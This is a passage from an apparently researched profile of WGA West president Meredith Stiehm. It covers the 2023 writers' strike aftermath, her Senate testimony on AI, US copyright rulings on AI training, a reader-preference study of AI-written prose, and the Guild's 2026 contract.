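Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the agreement would be a model for other industries that create content. The rule on pay is probably the easiest part to copy. It lets employers experiment with AI while removing one of the simplest ways to use it against the people they hire.

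### The length of the strike and its aftermath

Camera operators, set dressers and drivers also lost work because of the strike. Showrunners, worried about their writers and crews, asked to meet the Guild's leaders. Todd Holmes, who teaches entertainment management at California State University, Northridge, estimated that the writers' and actors' strikes had cost California's economy about $5 billion by late September.

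Stiehm agreed that the strike had been "way too long" but blamed the companies. "When we got serious, we got it done in a reasonable amount of time," she told Deadline. The companies went 102 days without making an offer, which supports her view of the first part of the strike. After that, the blame is harder to assign. The AMPTP said the Guild had barely changed its position on staffing and had not answered its proposals of 18 August. The Guild said it had made a counterproposal on 15 August and the studios had not changed their own offer.

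Holding out after August won the writers better terms. The August offer had no bonus for successful streaming shows and guaranteed a paid second draft to only a small group of screenwriters. The final contract included the bonus and extended the second-draft guarantee to anyone hired to write a screenplay for up to twice the minimum fee.

Whether the strike was worth it financially depends on how long the gains last. The Guild estimated that the deal was worth $147 million a year more than the offer of 1 May, or about $12,800 for each of the 11,500 writers. At that average rate, a staff writer who lost a $91,000 season to the strike would need about seven years to make up the money. Stiehm said the contract had set precedents for future negotiations, so its value would outlast its three-year term. Members voted on the contract between 2 and 9 October, and 99% approved.

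The Guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. The strike took up the first months of that season and delayed many shows, so it must account for some of the drop. But the studios had started cutting back before the strike. A record 599 scripted series ran in 2022, and media companies cut nearly 20,000 jobs in the 18 months before the deal because of heavy debts and doubts about whether streaming would be profitable. The Guild's count doesn't show how much of the drop each cause explains. The new staffing minimums could do little about the drop, because they apply only when a company decides to make a show.

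## Public views on AI and the end of the presidency

Stiehm gave her fullest known statement on AI to senators in Washington on 13 September 2023, the 135th day of the strike. She spoke at the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums" organised by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also attended. Stiehm called herself the "lone artist at the table".

### The Senate speech

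Stiehm said that people write from experience, including joy, regret and self-loathing. She argued that AI has no experience, so it "cannot really create" and can only mimic people who do. She said companies wanted to use writers' work for this without consent, payment or credit, which she called "plagiarism" in writing and "intellectual property theft" in legal terms. The full text is in the WGA's *IATSE Appreciation, a Power Trip, and Talking AI in DC* (2023).

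In the rest of the speech, Stiehm argued that most artists needed laws on AI because, unlike film and television writers, they had no strong union to bargain for them. She added that even the Guild could not address all its concerns through bargaining. One reason is that it bargains with studios, while much AI training happens at technology companies that do not employ its members. The contract agreed 11 days later supported her point, since it protected pay and credit but left training unresolved.

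Stiehm wanted any future policy to rest on three principles: consent, compensation and the protection of human jobs. She also said that AI had "great potential to assist the creative community". This is hard to reconcile with her statement in the same speech that AI "is the replacement of human creativity with theft", because a program that helps writers has usually been trained on the same scripts and books as one that replaces them. The two statements are consistent only if the first referred to programs whose makers had asked permission to use their training material and paid for it.

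A year later, TIME put Stiehm on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. She made the same argument to the magazine, saying that AI "doesn't have a unique point of view" and that anything it generated that seemed to offer one was "based on actual human work".

Stiehm's subject in both cases was labour and authorship. She told the senators that writers on the picket line often used the word "existential". She was talking about whether writing careers would survive, though in debates about AI the word usually refers to human extinction. Stiehm seems to have made no public statement on wider risks such as AI-assisted weapons or people losing control of AI. Schumer held a separate forum on "doomsday scenarios" that December, and *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists nobody from the Writers Guild among the speakers.

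### Is it plagiarism, and is it theft?

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as your own, and is mainly a breach of professional rules. Copyright infringement means copying protected work without permission or a legal excuse. A writer who presents a scene from an 1890s play as their own is plagiarising, but this isn't infringement because the play's copyright has expired. Someone who posts the *Cold Case* pilot script online infringes copyright even if they credit Stiehm, although the credit means they haven't plagiarised it.

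Copyright does not protect style either. Stiehm warned the senators that AI could produce a pilot "in the style of a writer like me", but anyone may write a drama that uses the format of *Cold Case*. Infringement requires copying something more specific, such as dialogue or a detailed plot, whether a person or a program does the writing.

Writers have a better legal case against training, because a company normally copies whole works to train on them. American law excuses some copying as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" purpose, meaning one that does something new with the material, favours the copier.

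The table shows the main US rulings on AI training, along with the *New York Times* case, in which the Guild has taken a side. The 2025 outcomes come from a summary by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah.

| Case | What the company copied | Ruling on fair use | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Legal summaries, for a research tool | Not fair use (February 2025) | Upheld on appeal, 29 September 2026 |
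| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, for a large language model | Training was fair use; building a library of pirated books was not (2025) | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books, for a large language model | Fair use, on the evidence presented (2025) | Trial due on other issues as of July 2026 |
| New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI | News articles, for large language models | None by July 2026 | Guild filed briefs for the *Times* in October 2026 |

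The Anthropic ruling is the hardest to reconcile with Stiehm's claim. The judge accepted the training but objected to how the company had obtained many of the books, at least seven million of which came from pirate libraries. The word "theft" fits that piracy much better than it fits the training. The settlement was the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to LexisNexis, but it did not establish that training requires permission.

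The Meta ruling was better for writers than its result suggests. According to Contreras, the judge thought that training a language model on copyrighted work would usually not be fair use. Meta won because the authors' lawyers had not presented enough evidence.

Ross is the clearest win for copyright owners and the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use. The company, also called Ross, built a rival to Westlaw using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. The court treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

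Lawyers disagree about the importance of the decision. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) took the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance criticised the judges for protecting the headnotes at all. It based its objection on merger, the rule that copyright does not cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

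Before the decision, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's AI did not generate text, that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. Scripts are much more creative than headnotes, which helps writers. But a general-purpose chatbot competes less directly with any one script, and judges have tended to see training such a system as highly transformative, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

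Stiehm's claim of "theft" went further than the courts have so far supported. She had also told the senators that she was not a lawyer and that the law was unsettled, as it still is more than three years later.

### Can AI write as well as a professional?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, many of which are highly selective. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a named author, working from the same detailed instructions about content. The 50 authors included Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang.

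The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini instructions and examples. Separately, they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without being told which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 MFA-trained readers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

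| Readers and question | Chose AI given instructions | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General, better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and those for AI given instructions are calculated from its odds ratios. Odds ratios make the gaps sound larger. For example, the 74% in the table corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (2.85 to 1) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.35 to 1).

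Experts clearly preferred human writing when the AI was given only instructions, partly because its prose was full of clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés and reversed the experts' preference. An AI detector identified 97% of the excerpts from AI given only instructions but only 3% of those from fine-tuned AI. Readers as a whole preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors.

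These results count against any claim that AI can't write short passages as well as professionals. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The fine-tuned model's text was not taken verbatim from the authors' books, so it is also wrong to say that AI "can only copy", if copying means repeating existing sentences.

The study is weaker evidence about originality. The researchers chose the style and much of the content, so they were partly testing imitation. They also did not test television scripts, which have to sustain a plot and characters for an hour or, in a series, for years. And Stiehm may have meant that creating something requires lived experience, whatever the result looks like. A blind test can't settle that, because readers judge only the text.

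The study supports Stiehm's other complaint, that AI depends on human work. The AI did best after training on the authors' own books, and the median cost of training it and generating the text was $81 per author. The researchers estimated this at about 0.3% of what their MFA-trained writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript, not counting the human work needed to turn raw AI text into a publishable book.

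This creates a tension in Stiehm's case. The better AI writes, the more it threatens writers' sales, which strengthens the market-harm argument against fair use but makes it harder to maintain that AI can't create. Chakrabarty and colleagues presented their results as evidence on market harm, but the results apply most directly to a company that trains AI on one author's complete works, and most of the lawsuits concern much broader training.

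### The Guild's work on AI policy

Schumer's forums led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but not to a law. The roadmap gave Senate committees directions for writing bills but contained no specific legislation, according to IATSE, the union for film and stage crews. The Guild sent comments on AI to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, and more than 400 members of the two Guilds sent their own.

Stiehm's name is on the Guild's endorsement of the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff, then a California congressman, introduced in April 2024. The bill would have required AI developers to tell the Register of Copyrights which copyrighted works they had used for training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website about AI and copyright, gave the deadlines as 30 days before release for new systems and, for existing ones, 30 days after the law took effect.

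Schiff's press release, which the Directors Guild republished in DGA (2024), quoted Stiehm calling the bill "an important first step" and Lisa Takeuchi Cullen endorsing it as president of the Writers Guild of America East. Stiehm's description was fair, since the bill would have let writers find out whether their work was in the training data, which they would need to know before they could sue, but would not have required developers to get consent or pay anyone. TIME mistakenly reported that the bill would require AI companies to comply with copyright law, which they already have to do.

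The bill did not become law. Schiff, by then a senator, introduced a successor with the Utah Republican John Curtis in February 2026. It would add a public database of the notices, according to Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026). The Guild endorsed that bill too, after Stiehm had left office.

In December 2024, the board of the Writers Guild of America West, which Stiehm led, and the council of the Writers Guild of America East sent a joint open letter to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. The Atlantic had just reported that AI companies were training on a data set of subtitles from thousands of films and television episodes, including *The Sopranos* and *The Simpsons*. The two bodies accused the studios of doing "nothing to stop this theft" and demanded immediate legal action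 against the AI companies. The letter was not a personal statement by Stiehm.

The Guilds had to ask the studios to sue because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts. The Guilds also argued that the studios had a duty to sue. According to TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take 'Immediate Legal Action' on AI Companies*, the Guilds said that a writer's separated rights in an original script included the right to use it for AI training. Studios hold such rights "in trust" under the Minimum Basic Agreement, so the Guilds said the studios had to protect them. Even if that is correct, the duty covers only writers with separated rights, which many people who write episodes of an existing series do not have.

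The studios declined to comment or did not respond, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Disney sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, but the case was about pictures of its characters, not writers' scripts, and there is no evidence that the letter prompted it. In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license characters for the video generator Sora, according to PYMNTS.

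The Guild sent a letter supporting California's Assembly Bill 412, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. The bill would require AI developers to tell copyright owners how they had used the owners' material in training. WGA West does not name who signed the letter or give the bill's outcome.

The Guild also held the meetings on AI that the 2023 contract entitled it to. By 2025, according to its magazine, Written By, it had met with every major studio individually and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the Guild had to rely largely on what studios and members told it. The board had appointed a committee, co-chaired by Deric Hughes and John Rogers, to collect writers' experiences of AI.

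### The handover and the 2026 contract

Stiehm's second term ended in September 2025. Michele Mulroney, vice-president since 2021, was the only candidate for president and received 2,241 votes from 2,567 valid ballots (87%), according to WGA's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2025 Officers and Board of Directors* (2025). Members cast about a third fewer ballots than in 2023, when they were on strike and Stiehm had an opponent.

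Stiehm had no formal role in the next contract talks. She was not on the negotiating committee that WGA (2025) announced in November 2025, with John August and Danielle Sanchez-Witzel as co-chairs and Ellen Stutzman again as chief negotiator. She was also not among the 14 people on the initial list of board candidates in June 2026, and she does not appear to have made a prominent public statement on AI since leaving office.

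The 2026 talks went much faster than those of 2023. Michigan Public's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported that the two sides announced a tentative agreement on 4 April, after less than a month. The Guilds concentrated on their health fund, which was strained by fewer jobs and higher medical costs. The companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million in new money over four years, while writers accepted higher premiums and stricter coverage rules. Most minimum pay will rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the other three.

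According to a WGA summary, the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and now also requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

The rule falls well short of the consent and compensation that Stiehm called for in the Senate. The Guild can ask for payment, but the summary mentions no guaranteed payment and no power to block a licence. The duty to notify also applies only when there is a licence, so it does not help when AI companies train on scripts without one. The rule does at least let the Guild learn about licensing deals and raise the question of writers' share.

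WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. The 90% approval was lower than the 99% in 2023. The contract runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual, so writers will have to wait longer for their next scheduled chance to bargain over AI training.
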